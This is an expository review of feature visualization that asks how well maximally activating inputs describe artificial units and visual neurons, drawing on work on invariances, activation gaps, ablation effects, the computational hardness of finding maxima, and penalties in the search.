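Berkes and Wiskott point out that a maximum generally has no exact invariances, although people often describe a unit by a feature and an invariance, such as "responds to an edge, wherever the edge lies". At an ordinary input, some small changes leave the response the same, just as walking along a contour line on a hillside keeps one's height the same. At the maximum, as at a summit, every small change lowers the response. For quadratic units, the only exceptions occur when there is no linear term and the largest eigenvalues are equal.

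Ordinary images have the opposite problem, because endless different changes leave the activation exactly the same. Images of fixed length with N pixels form a surface of N − 1 dimensions, and the images on it with the same activation as an ordinary image form a contour of N − 2 dimensions. Most changes along this contour have no simple description. Finding that a unit ignores a small rotation of some photograph tells us little, because the unit ignores countless other changes too.

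Berkes and Wiskott therefore look for the directions in which the activation falls most slowly from the maximum. They tried this on 50 quadratic units trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches, taken by moving, rotating and zooming a window over photographs. Training favoured outputs that changed slowly over time. The trained units resembled complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to stripes of a certain orientation regardless of exactly where the bright and dark stripes fall.

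For one of these units, the maximizing input was a patch of stripes that faded towards the edges. Shifting the stripes by a quarter of a cycle left 99.6 percent of the response, which agrees with the 99.7 percent ratio between the unit's two largest eigenvalues, 6.54 and 6.56. Changing the orientation of the stripes reduced the response much more. It fell below 80 percent of the maximum once the angle between the original and altered images, treated as vectors of pixel values, reached 55 degrees.

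The maximizing input shows the position of the stripes as clearly as their orientation, so it doesn't reveal that the unit's response barely depends on position. The minimizing input may not help either. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports a simulation in which the images that least activated a complex cell, out of 200,000 naturalistic ones, had no coherent pattern in common. This is because squared responses reach their minimum, zero, for every image that doesn't match the filters.

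Flat directions were common in the trained units. Berkes and Wiskott compared each unit's second derivatives with 50,000 from random quadratic functions matched to the same image data. Of the directions they tested, 28 percent were flatter than chance would explain, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three such directions. In most of these units, therefore, the activation does not fall equally fast in every direction.

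### Peak or flank?

Small changes to the image near b barely change the activation, which makes the activation easy to predict but makes those changes hard to detect from it. Neuroscientists have long debated what this implies for tuning curves, which plot a neuron's average firing rate against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar.

A common measure of how well a neuron distinguishes neighbouring stimuli is the Fisher information. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, give it for a typical model of neural noise as

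J(s) = τ f′(s)²/f(s),

where f(s) is the firing rate for stimulus s, f′(s) is the slope of the tuning curve and τ is the time over which one counts spikes. At the peak the slope is zero, so J is zero too. For a bell-shaped curve without background firing, J is greatest at 1.41 widths from the peak, where the firing rate is only a little over a third of its maximum.

But the Fisher information covers only very small differences between stimuli. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, used a broader measure. For each firing rate, they calculated how much observing it reduces uncertainty about which stimulus was present, then averaged this reduction over the rates that a given stimulus produces.

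Which stimuli the neuron encoded best depended on how much its firing rate varied from one presentation to the next. For a neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve and little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, close to where the curve is steepest. With four times as much noise, the best-encoded stimulus was the one at the peak. Noise makes intermediate firing rates the most ambiguous, because such a rate may come from a weaker stimulus whose response was raised by noise or a stronger one whose response was lowered, whereas a very high rate almost certainly comes from a stimulus near the peak.

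Butts and Goldman found the same shift in models of real neurons. For a cricket neuron that detects wind direction, the best-encoded directions were 67 degrees from the peak, but tripling the measured noise moved the optimum to the peak. For a neuron in the visual cortex with an average firing rate, the optimum was already at the peak. Yarrow and Seriès add that the optimum also depends on the number of neurons and the task. It is on the flank when the population is large or the stimuli to be told apart are very similar.

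An artificial unit returns the same activation every time it receives the same image, which suggests the low-noise case. If so, the activation distinguishes poorly between images close to the maximizing input. However, Butts and Goldman count as noise anything that varies but isn't part of the property in question. If one asks how well a unit's activation reveals the angle of an edge, changes in the edge's position and contrast act as noise, and the peak may be the most informative place. The maximizing input doesn't show where the flanks are in either case, because that depends on the width of the hill.

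### Measured landscapes

In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022), an algorithm adjusted synthetic images to raise the firing rate of neurons in monkeys. The images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The experimenters then measured the responses to images around the one the algorithm had found, and these responses formed smooth, bell-shaped hills.

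*Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds* (Wang, 2023) reports that a bell-shaped surface explained a median of 72 percent of the variation in the neurons' responses, where noise in the recordings limited the explainable share to about 88 percent. For units in the image classifier VGG-16, the median was 92 percent. A bell shape is expected, since any smooth function forms a hill around an interior maximum, but the hill's width is more informative. The hills were broadest in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, narrower in the intermediate area V4, and narrowest in the inferotemporal cortex, which responds to complex shapes. They also narrowed with depth in seven artificial networks. The maximum of a deep unit therefore predicts activations in a smaller neighbourhood than that of a shallow one.

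Such a neighbourhood contains few photographs. Wang measured distances on a scale trained to match human judgements of similarity, on which two random photographs are 0.56 apart on average. The neurons' hills were typically 0.37 wide. For 1,000 photographs taken from a collection of 50,000, the nearest other photograph was 0.36 away on average, and only 121 had a neighbour within 0.3.

*On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) examines contours, the sets of images that produce the same activation. On two-dimensional maps from 90 recordings, the contours near a peak were usually single closed loops. As activation fell, they broke up or ran off the edge of the map, sooner in V1 than in the inferotemporal cortex. One inferotemporal neuron responded most to a round, reddish-pink object. Its contour at 80 percent of the maximum ran through nearly the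 whole circle of hues, so its response depended little on the object's colour, even though the colour is conspicuous in the maximizing image. Most contours corresponded to image changes that were hard to name.

For artificial units, Wang and Ponce could search all the images the generator can produce. They sampled 60 units from each of six layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Starting from a unit's peak, they looked for the nearest and the farthest image with a given activation. In the second-to-last layer, the farthest was on average only 1.77 times as far away as the nearest. They regard such a peak as nearly round, but if the activation falls quadratically, the peak curves about three times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest. Peaks in the middle layers were much more elongated.

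How round a peak is also depends on how one measures distance. Wang's dissertation reports the curvature at the peaks of 40 units in AlexNet, another image classifier, with distance measured in the generator's 4,096 input numbers instead of by visual similarity. For a single unit, the curvatures in different directions spanned four to nine orders of magnitude. Much of this spread comes from the generator, because changing some of its input numbers alters the picture far more than changing others.

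Farther from the peak, the activation no longer resembled one round hill. At the same activation level, searches from random starting points found images farther from the peak than any found by searching outwards from it. They were 1.5 to 1.6 times as far in two middle layers, and the ratio was larger in the higher layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that the units have several separate peaks. This assumes that a search can reach every part of a connected contour, and a search that got stuck would produce the same result. If they are right, hidden second peaks like those in the previous section's examples are common in this network.

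Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, later tested neurons in many more directions. Using a generator that produces realistic objects, they varied the final image of each search along 10 to 20 directions at right angles to one another. When the search had raised the firing rate strongly, 342 of 660 directions measurably changed the firing rate. Of these, 52 percent gave a bell-shaped curve and 12 percent gave a curve that only rose or only fell. Along the remaining directions, the image changed by a comparable amount, but any effect on the firing rate was too small to distinguish from noise.

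After searches that had raised the firing rate less, only 25 percent of the measurable curves were bell-shaped and 36 percent were ramps. A ramp through the supposed maximum shows that the search stopped before reaching a maximum, at a point where the gradient isn't zero. A limit on curvature then no longer guarantees that nearby images have almost the same activation.

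## How far are maximal activations from typical ones?

A guarantee about inputs close to the maximum is of little use if ordinary inputs are never close to it. For a simple unit, we can calculate exactly how far ordinary activations are from the maximum.

A simple example is a unit that computes a weighted sum w·x, where the weight vector w has length 1. If the input x consists of d independent random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the activation follows the same bell curve. About 95 percent of activations lie between −2 and 2, and the highest activation among a million random inputs is about 5.

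The length of such an input is close to √d, because its squared length is a sum of d numbers that average 1. Among all inputs of length √d, the one that points along the weights has the highest activation, which is also √d.

| Input | Number of values, d | Standard deviation of typical activations | Highest activation at ordinary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch, 8 by 8 | 64 | 1 | 8 |
| Grey digit, 28 by 28 | 784 | 1 | 28 |
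| Small colour image, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 1 | 55 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 1 | 388 |

The gap is so large because a random input with many values is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction, including that of the unit's weights. When the input has 150,528 values, its component along the weights is usually less than one percent of its length, while the maximizing input lies entirely along the weights.

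A small change is enough to produce an extreme activation. Adding 10w to a random input of this size changes the input by only 2.6 percent of its length but raises its activation by 10, twice the highest activation among a million random inputs.

Because of this gap, it also makes more sense to compare prediction errors for ordinary inputs with the spread of typical activations than with the full range. A decoder that predicts 0 for every random input is off by 0.8 on average, which is only 0.1 percent of this unit's range of −388 to 388, but it can't tell any input from any other. If the unit passes its sum through ReLU, its activations run from 0 to 388 and every ordinary input is nearer the minimum. A decoder could then answer the top-or-bottom question correctly for all of them without looking at the visualization.

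A viewer who knows that the unit is linear can still work out its weights from the maximizing input, however atypical that input is. But in other units, the direction that dominates at the maximum may have little influence on ordinary activations. For example, let v and w be two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and consider the unit

f(x) = v·x + 0.1(w·x)².

On random inputs, v·x accounts for 98 percent of the variance in the activation. But on inputs of length 388, the squared term can reach about 15,000, while v·x can't exceed 388. The maximum is about 15,055, and the two inputs that reach it are less than one degree from w and −w. The visualization would therefore show almost nothing of v.

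### Correlated pixels

The figure of 388 is too high for most units that respond to the common patterns in photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so photographs vary a lot in a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness, and very little in most other directions. The typical activations of a unit that responds to a broad pattern are therefore more spread out and closer to its maximum.

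Suppose an image has two pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Its typical length is √2, or 1.41, so the highest activation among images of that length is 1.41 for any unit with weights of length 1. If the pixels were independent, this maximum would be 1.41 standard deviations above the unit's mean activation. The correlation lowers that distance to 1.03 standard deviations for a unit with equal positive weights, because its typical activations have a standard deviation of 1.38. It raises the distance to 4.5 standard deviations for a unit that responds to the difference between the pixels, because its typical activations have a standard deviation of only 0.32.

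Unconstrained gradient ascent tends to produce high-frequency noise. This suggests that many units trained on photographs are sensitive to patterns that photographs hardly contain, as well as to the common patterns that training should favour.

Restricting the search to common patterns narrows the gap further. Berkes and Wiskott did this for their 16-by-16-pixel patches. They described each patch by 50 numbers instead of 256, keeping the patterns in which the patches varied most, and rescaled these numbers so that they were uncorrelated and varied equally. A weighted-sum unit with such inputs has a maximum of √50, or about 7 standard deviations, compared with 16 for 256 independent pixels. (Their own units were quadratic, so neither figure applies to them directly.)

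Iyer and Burge (2019), in *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons*, found that a bell curve is a realistic distribution of responses for models of neurons in the early visual system, provided that the model rescales the response by a suitable normalization factor. Activations many standard deviations above the mean are then practically absent from natural images. The activations of deeper units can have longer tails.

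Berkes and Wiskott warned in 2006 that the optimal stimulus may lie in a region that ordinary inputs rarely reach. Other stimuli may then drive the unit more often and be more relevant for describing it. They write that an activation at the optimal stimulus far outside the normal range is a sign of this problem. For some quadratic units, the activation has a peak even when the input's length isn't fixed. They suggest showing that peak instead if it falls where inputs are common, for instance within the densest region that holds 75 percent of the data, though they admit that this threshold is arbitrary. They also maintain that optimal stimuli are "extremely informative in practice".

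### When the search never meets a natural input

If the search visits only inputs that never occur naturally, a unit's behaviour during the search need not have anything to do with its behaviour on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues prove this as Lemma 2 of their paper. Let g and h be any two units with bounded, non-negative activations. Consider the set of natural inputs and the set of all inputs that the search on h visits, from the starting noise to the final image. If the two sets don't overlap, there is a neural network N such that

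N(x) = g(x) for natural inputs, and N(x) = h(x) for inputs on the search path,

in both cases with probability 1. For example, g might respond to dog fur and h to wheels. N would then respond to fur in every photograph, but a search that saw only the activations along its path would find wheels.

The lemma holds because a function's values on one set of inputs don't restrict its values on a separate set, and neural networks are flexible enough to represent both sets of values. The lemma covers every natural input at once. Unlike the reversed function described earlier, N can change continuously in the space between the two sets of inputs.

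The lemma defines the path by searching on h, and a gradient search on N follows the same path only if N and h also have the same gradients there. The lemma doesn't include this condition, but it holds if N equals h in a small neighbourhood of the path, which the space between the sets makes possible.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that photographs and the images produced by a search plausibly don't overlap, since a search that begins with noise never produces images that resemble photographs. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and it was right for 99.49 percent of new images from both sets. The remaining errors could mean that the sets overlap slightly or that the classifier is imperfect. Some searches start from a photograph, which violates the assumption of no overlap at the first step.

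Lemma 2 shows that such a network exists, but it doesn't limit the size of N or give a probability that training on photographs would produce such a network. It also shows that a viewer who generalizes from the search to photographs is relying on a link between the two that the search itself can't establish.

### Measured gaps

In a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues observed a large gap between the activations produced by synthesized and natural images. They say synthesized images usually produce substantially higher activations, but don't give a typical ratio.

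The gap was smaller in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For some of its units, certain photographs produced slightly higher activations than the visualization did, so the search must have missed the true maximum for those units. The smaller gap makes sense because adversarially trained units are less sensitive to small changes, which are what push the weighted-sum unit described above to extreme activations. But visualizations of this network still didn't look natural. The classifier that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on images from another network distinguished them from photographs with 99.19 percent accuracy. An image can therefore produce activations in the normal range without being typical.

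Simple drawings can also produce extreme activations. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves of a particular orientation. They drew plain curves with different orientations and curvatures, some of which raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet photographs.

Bladon and Bent report a fourfold difference for the face region of their brain model, but this is harder to interpret. They compared the optimized image with one portrait photograph and one line drawing, both converted to grey and shown as 64-frame still clips. A search through many photographs might have found one that activated the region much more strongly, so the comparison doesn't show how far the optimized image's activation exceeds the natural range. They caution that the model doesn't treat the image as a face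 in any everyday sense.

Images can also drive living neurons beyond their naturally occurring levels of activity. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did this at recorded sites in the visual area V4, using images designed with a neural network.

Synthesized images don't always have to go that far. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search that changes an image as much as possible while keeping a unit's activation high, rather than maximizing it. Across 77 units with ten runs each, most of the resulting images still produced activations within the top 0.1 percent of those for natural images. These activations were comparable to or higher than those for photographs of the category the unit represents.

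### Which inputs carry a unit's effect?

High activations could be rare and still matter most if a unit influenced the network's answers mainly when it responded strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested this on ResNet-50 in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set the units' activations to 0, one unit at a time, and ran the network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

A unit's impact on a photograph is the average of two changes, with signs chosen so that a positive number means the unit had helped. The first is the change in whether the network's answer was correct, divided by its total number of correct answers. The second is the change in the loss, divided by the total loss. The photographs were then ranked by how strongly they activated the unit, and the absolute values of the impacts were added up from the top down. If every photograph mattered equally, the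 top 10 percent would account for 10 percent of the total.

| Photographs with the highest activations | Share of a unit's effect, average over all units | First layer | Last group of layers | Effect per photograph, compared with the average photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 8.6 times |
| Top 0.2% (100) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% (1,000) | 10% | 2.7% | 14% | 5.1 times |
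| Top 10% (5,000) | 31% | 12% | 39% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% (25,000) | 77% | 55% | 85% | 1.5 times |

Each of the 15 photographs that activate a unit most strongly has more than eight times the effect of an average photograph, but they are so few that together they account for about a quarter of one percent of the total. The effect is spread almost evenly across photographs in the first layer. It is more concentrated in later layers, but even there the top 10 percent of photographs account for well under half of it.

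These figures are a problem for common methods of describing units, which rely on the most strongly activating images. Oikarinen and Weng point out that MILAN, which automatically writes a description of each unit, uses only the top 15 images, and that their own earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, uses the top 100. A synthesized image that activates a unit more strongly than every photograph is not among the ranked images.

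The measurement may overstate the importance of ordinary photographs. If a unit returns about 5 for nearly every photograph, setting it to 0 could disturb nearly every answer, even though a constant 5 carries no information about any particular photograph. Replacing each activation with the unit's average would remove only the informative part, and the effect might then be more concentrated at the extremes. The measurement also adds up the sizes of the changes without their signs, so thousands of tiny changes count whether they help or harm. Even so, the top 0.2 percent would have to matter many times more than it does here to account for most of what a unit does.

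### Different content at different activations

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the danger that maximizing images may leave out features that produce only, say, 70 percent of the highest activation. The top photographs' small share would be harmless if weaker activations came from weaker versions of the same thing, because a viewer could then expect the activation to fall as images resembled the maximizing input less.

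Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of two units in the last group of layers into eight equal intervals, from 0 to the highest value, and plotted which classes of photograph fell into each. Unit 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, but existing methods describe only its response to snow. Unit 140 responds mostly to birds throughout, but to different kinds of bird at different activations. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each unit as a weighted sum of several concepts. They fit this sum to the whole range of activations and test it by predicting activations for new images.

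The charts rely on class labels for whole photographs, so they can't show which part of a photograph activated the unit. Some of the dogs may be huskies in snow, in which case the two responses would be less separate than they look. Cammarata and colleagues had the same problem with a curve detector. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so the researchers had to trace the activation back through the previous layer to confirm that the round outline was responsible.

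That curve detector behaved much more as a viewer would hope. One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, hand-sorted more than 800 images, drawn equally from each interval of the unit's activation range, without seeing their activations. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization. Weakly positive ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines. The most negative values, which ReLU sets to zero, came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

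Even for this unit, strong activations were extremely rare. It was active in 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and frequency fell exponentially as activation rose. To judge how much each activation level mattered, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied it by its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the unit's total activation. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and in many images they found subtle curves that the sorting had missed. This is good evidence about one unit, but they chose it because it looked like a clear case, and they acknowledge that not every unit is meaningful.

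In the brain, too, activations below the maximum can correspond to specific features. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* examines neurons in the monkey visual areas V1 and V4 that respond to most stimuli in a graded way. The study used computer models of the neurons to find each one's most and least activating images, both by synthesizing images and by screening large collections. Both high and low activity corresponded to coherent combinations of visual features. The maximizing image of such a neuron therefore leaves out the features associated with low activity.

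In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) gave four language models texts with known categories, such as news about business, sport or technology, and recorded the activations of individual units. A unit's activations for each category roughly followed a bell curve, and the averages differed between categories. These curves had limited overlap for the units most strongly associated with a category, and more overlap for units with weaker associations.

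They also read samples from different parts of these curves. One unit in Llama-3.2-3B was mainly associated with technology news. Texts near the average of its technology curve were about microprocessors and other core topics. Texts at the upper edge mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and one at the lower edge mentioned marathon runners. For this unit, the clearest examples of the category were in the middle of the curve, not at the top. This is suggestive, but it is based on three texts per position.

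Their main test was to set activations to 0 only when they fell within 2.5 standard deviations of a category's average, and to compare this with setting the same units to 0 for every text. If categories occupy separate ranges, the narrower intervention should damage the chosen category just as much and the others less. The drops in accuracy on news topics, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Chosen category, units always set to 0 | Chosen category, only within its range | Other categories, units always set to 0 | Other categories, only within that range |
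|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 87 | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |

The result for GPT-2 supports the idea of separate ranges. But in Llama, the other categories still lost 48 points, so many of their activations must have fallen within the chosen category's range. A single unit's activation therefore narrows down a text's category but does not identify it with certainty. Both interventions covered a large share of one layer's units (50 percent in GPT-2 and 30 percent in Llama), so the results describe large groups of units better than individual ones.

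Some researchers now account for the whole range of activations in their methods. According to Oikarinen and Weng, La Rosa and co-authors split each vision unit's activations into five ranges in 2023 and explained each range separately, though this required 15 concepts per unit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) picks its example images at random from ten equal activation intervals, because the top examples alone can mislead. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) explains vision units within a specified range and also shows images that activate the unit in that range but don't fit the explanation.

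*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) still starts with images that consistently produce high activations, proposes concepts they might share, and then checks those concepts. The check can reject a wrong proposal. But for a unit like the one that responds to snow and dogs, a method that draws its proposals only from the highest activations would probably never propose dogs.

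## How much of a visualization comes from the search and not from the unit?

Geirhos and colleagues' theorems assume that the search has found a unit's true maximum. A real search returns an image whose activation is only a lower bound on that maximum. Other images may activate the unit more strongly, so even the halfway guess loses its guarantee. The image also depends on where the search started, which images it could reach and which penalties the researcher added.

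### Calculating the maximum from the weights

Someone who knows a network's weights could try to calculate the maximum exactly. As long as every ReLU stays on or stays off, the unit is affine, so a computer can quickly find the best image for any one on-off pattern, but the number of patterns makes the full search difficult. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, gave each ReLU a yes-or-no variable so that standard optimization software could handle the whole network, and they suggested feature visualization as a use. Such software returns the true maximum if it finishes, but maximizing the output of a trained ReLU network is NP-hard in general, as *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) notes.

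The problem is this hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network ever returns a positive number. The proof starts from a problem about dividing the points of a graph into two groups. A unit can encode that problem by summing w|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of pixels, where each pair has its own positive or negative weight w. With three pixels and weights of 2, 2 and −3 for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), the maximum is 4, at (1, 0, 0) and its inverse, (0, 1, 1). A unit like this always has a maximizing image with only black and white pixels, but n pixels allow 2ⁿ such images, and no known method avoids an exponential search in every case.

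Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that estimating the maximum to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. Their construction encodes the puzzle of whether one can choose a person from each of ten groups so that all ten know one another. The network has ten inputs, one per group. It adds a point for each input that matches the number assigned to someone in that group, and another for each pair of chosen people who know each other. Its maximum is 10 + 45 = 55 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 54 otherwise. Subtracting 54 makes the maximum either 1 or no more than 0, so even an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of a million would show whether the puzzle has a solution.

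When an image has only a few pixels, the maximum can be found by enumeration. A hidden layer of n neurons divides the space of d-pixel images into at most about nᵈ regions, and one can find the best image in each region separately. For 1,000 neurons, that is up to about a million regions with two pixels and 10³⁰ with ten. Froese and colleagues proved that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no method does essentially better than this enumeration on all such networks. All these results concern the hardest networks, and the maximum of a particular trained unit may be much easier to find.

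### Searching without the weights

An experimenter who records from a living neuron can't look up any weights and can only present stimuli and measure the responses. If there is a limit on how steeply the response can change with the stimulus, the experimenter can in principle find the maximum, but the number of stimuli needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Suppose a unit has activations from 0 to 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 32, like the sensitive unit in the earlier example, and every query so far has returned 0. Dividing each pixel's brightness range into 16 equal parts divides the cube of images into 16ⁿ small cubes. After fewer than 16ⁿ queries, at least one small cube contains no query. The unit could have a spike there that rises to 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the faces, since the centre is 1/32 from each face and a slope of 32 is just enough. The searcher can't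 distinguish this unit from one that always returns 0.

| Values in the image | Queries needed to rule out a hidden spike of full height |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 256 |
| 3 | 4,096 |
| 10 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 64 (a grey patch of 8 by 8) | about 10⁷⁷ |
| 150,528 (a colour photograph) | about 10¹⁸¹²⁵⁴ |

The general bound in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) implies that guaranteeing an activation within ε of the maximum takes at least (L/2ε)ⁿ queries. In the worst case, no strategy does better than trying the points of a regular grid.

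Using the gradient as well as the activation does not remove the exponential growth, because the gradient is also zero everywhere outside the spike. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, shows that limiting the curvature only halves the exponent, but points out that a randomly chosen function is unlikely to be flat at every point the search tries. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) likewise says the functions behind such bounds, which are nearly constant with a few spikes, have little practical relevance. The bounds rule out a guarantee that the search will succeed on every unit, but they do not imply that it will fail on an ordinary one.

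### What gradient ascent returns

For a smooth unit, gradient ascent guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. Suppose the unit has the curvature limit K defined earlier, and the search uses a step size of 1/K with no limits on the pixels. Each step then raises the activation by at least |∇f|²/(2K). Since the total rise can't exceed the unit's range R, at least one of the first T images must satisfy

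|∇f| ≤ √(2KR/T).

With K = R = 1, 200 steps are enough to reach a gradient of 0.1 or less. A small gradient may mean that the search is near the maximum, but it also occurs near a lower peak, at a saddle point and on a plateau. Optimization theorists can exclude these cases by assuming that the gradient is zero only at the best point, but Benning considers this assumption completely implausible in machine learning.

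The starting noise can also determine much of the picture. For example, a unit might give every pixel a score and return the average. The score rises steadily from 0 at black to 0.6 at brightness 0.4, falls back to 0 at brightness 0.8, and then rises to 1 at white. The maximizing input is plain white, with an activation of 1. But a search that starts from uniform random noise moves every pixel below 0.8 to 0.4 and every pixel above 0.8 to 1. The result is dark grey except for a randomly scattered fifth of the pixels, which are white because the noise happened to be bright there.

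For an image of 150,528 values, practically every run on this unit ends within 0.002 of an activation of 0.68, even though the white image gives a higher activation. Even with ten pixels, only one run in ten million would find the white image. Nguyen and colleagues, like Erhan and colleagues before them, report that runs on real units agree. This agreement suggests that the noise has little influence, but not that the search has found the highest peak.

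Neuroscientists have the same problem. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) reviews experiments that used genetic algorithms, which keep many stimuli at once and recombine the most effective ones. Genetic algorithms are less likely to get stuck at a poor local maximum than a search that improves a single stimulus step by step. But without prior knowledge of the neuron, experimenters can't prove that they have found the best stimulus with any method.

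### Why the best input is often at the edge

For some networks, the maximizing input has to lie on the boundary of the allowed set. DiMattina and Zhang proved this in 2008 for layered networks that meet these conditions:

- every neuron's response increases as its summed input increases;
- no layer has more neurons than the layer before it;
- the weight matrix between each pair of layers is non-degenerate, meaning that it has the highest rank its size permits;
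- the stimulus consists of the values that the input neurons receive, such as the brightness of each pixel.

The proof follows the gradient back from the unit to the pixels. At each layer, the gradient is multiplied by the slopes of the response functions, which are all positive, and then by the weights. Under the second and third conditions, multiplying by the weights never turns a non-zero gradient into zero. The gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore never zero, so from any image inside the allowed set, some small step raises the activation. If the response functions have flat parts, as ReLU does, the maximum can be a plateau inside the set but not a peak.

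The second condition is essential. A unit with one input pixel and two hidden neurons can subtract one rising curve from another that rises earlier. If g is the logistic curve and x is the pixel's brightness, g(10(x − 0.3)) − g(10(x − 0.7)) peaks at about 0.76 when x = 0.5, in the middle of the allowed range.

Only the neurons that connect a unit to the input count towards this condition, so a network can grow wider overall and still satisfy it for some units. But image classifiers often violate it by the second layer. Suppose the first layer applies 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, at every second position, and a second-layer unit reads a 3-by-3 block of their outputs. That unit depends on 576 first-layer neurons but only 363 colour values, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover searches limited to the images a generator can produce, where Wang and Ponce found rounded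 hills.

When the maximum lies on the boundary, changing the boundary changes the visualization. For instance, if the only limit is on a stimulus's total power, the best stimulus always has the highest contrast allowed. The shape of the set of allowed stimuli matters too. Consider a unit that returns g(4a + b), where a and b are the brightness of two pixels relative to mid-grey. This unit satisfies all four conditions.

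| Allowed images | Maximizing input (a, b) | What the picture suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Box: each pixel from −1 to 1 | (1, 1) | Both pixels matter equally |
| Ball: a² + b² ≤ 1 | (0.97, 0.24) | The first pixel matters four times as much |
| Stretched ball: a² + b²/16 ≤ 1 | (0.71, 2.83) | The second pixel matters four times as much |

Only the ball gives the correct ratio of the weights. A researcher might have a good reason to use the stretched ball, for example if the second pixel varies four times as much as the first in a collection of photographs. The picture would then combine the unit's weights with the variation in the photographs, and a viewer who didn't know the shape of the set couldn't separate the two.

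*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) describes each image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The method fixes the magnitudes at their averages over natural images and searches only over the phases. An affine unit's activation is highest when each wave in the image lines up with the corresponding wave in the unit's weights, so the picture gets its phases from the unit and its magnitudes from the natural images. Two affine units whose weights have the same phases therefore produce the same picture, even if one responds mainly to fine detail and the other mainly to broad shapes.

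### Adding a penalty

Many methods also add a term that penalizes unnatural images. They search for the maximum of

f(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is large for images that the researcher wants to avoid and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues list penalties on extreme pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. Other methods have a similar effect without an explicit formula. They may blur the image after each step, shift or rotate it before each step, concentrate the changes near the centre, or start from an average photograph.

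The toy unit 3a − b, with both pixels between 0 and 1, shows how a penalty changes the result of the search. Suppose the pixels are neighbours and the researcher wants smooth images, so R = (a − b)². The first pixel stays at 1. Brightening the second pixel lowers the activation but also reduces the penalty, and the best trade-off is b = 1 − 1/(2λ) when λ is at least 0.5.

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Picture (a, b) | Activation |
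|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| 5 | (1, 0.9) | 2.1 |
| 50 | (1, 0.99) | 2.01 |

Brightening the second pixel lowers the unit's activation, but at λ = 5 the picture is almost uniformly bright, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the unit responds to brightness in both pixels. A unit that returns 3a and ignores the second pixel gives nearly the same picture, (1, 1), in which the second pixel is bright only because of the penalty.

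A viewer who knows R and λ can undo some of this. At the end of the search, f − λR has zero slope with respect to any pixel that isn't at its limit, so the slope of f for that pixel is λ times the slope of R. For λ = 5 and the picture (1, 0.9), this gives −1 for the second pixel, which is its true weight. A known penalty can therefore add information, as it did for affine units on a box. But if the unit isn't affine, the calculation gives the slope only at that one image, and viewers don't usually do it.

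Nguyen and colleagues also interpret a penalty as a *prior*, an assumption about how probable each image is before one considers the unit. With no penalty, all images count as equally probable. Penalizing the squared distance from the average image amounts to a bell-shaped prior centred on that image. On this interpretation, the search favours images that are both probable and strongly activating, and the researcher chooses how to weight the two.

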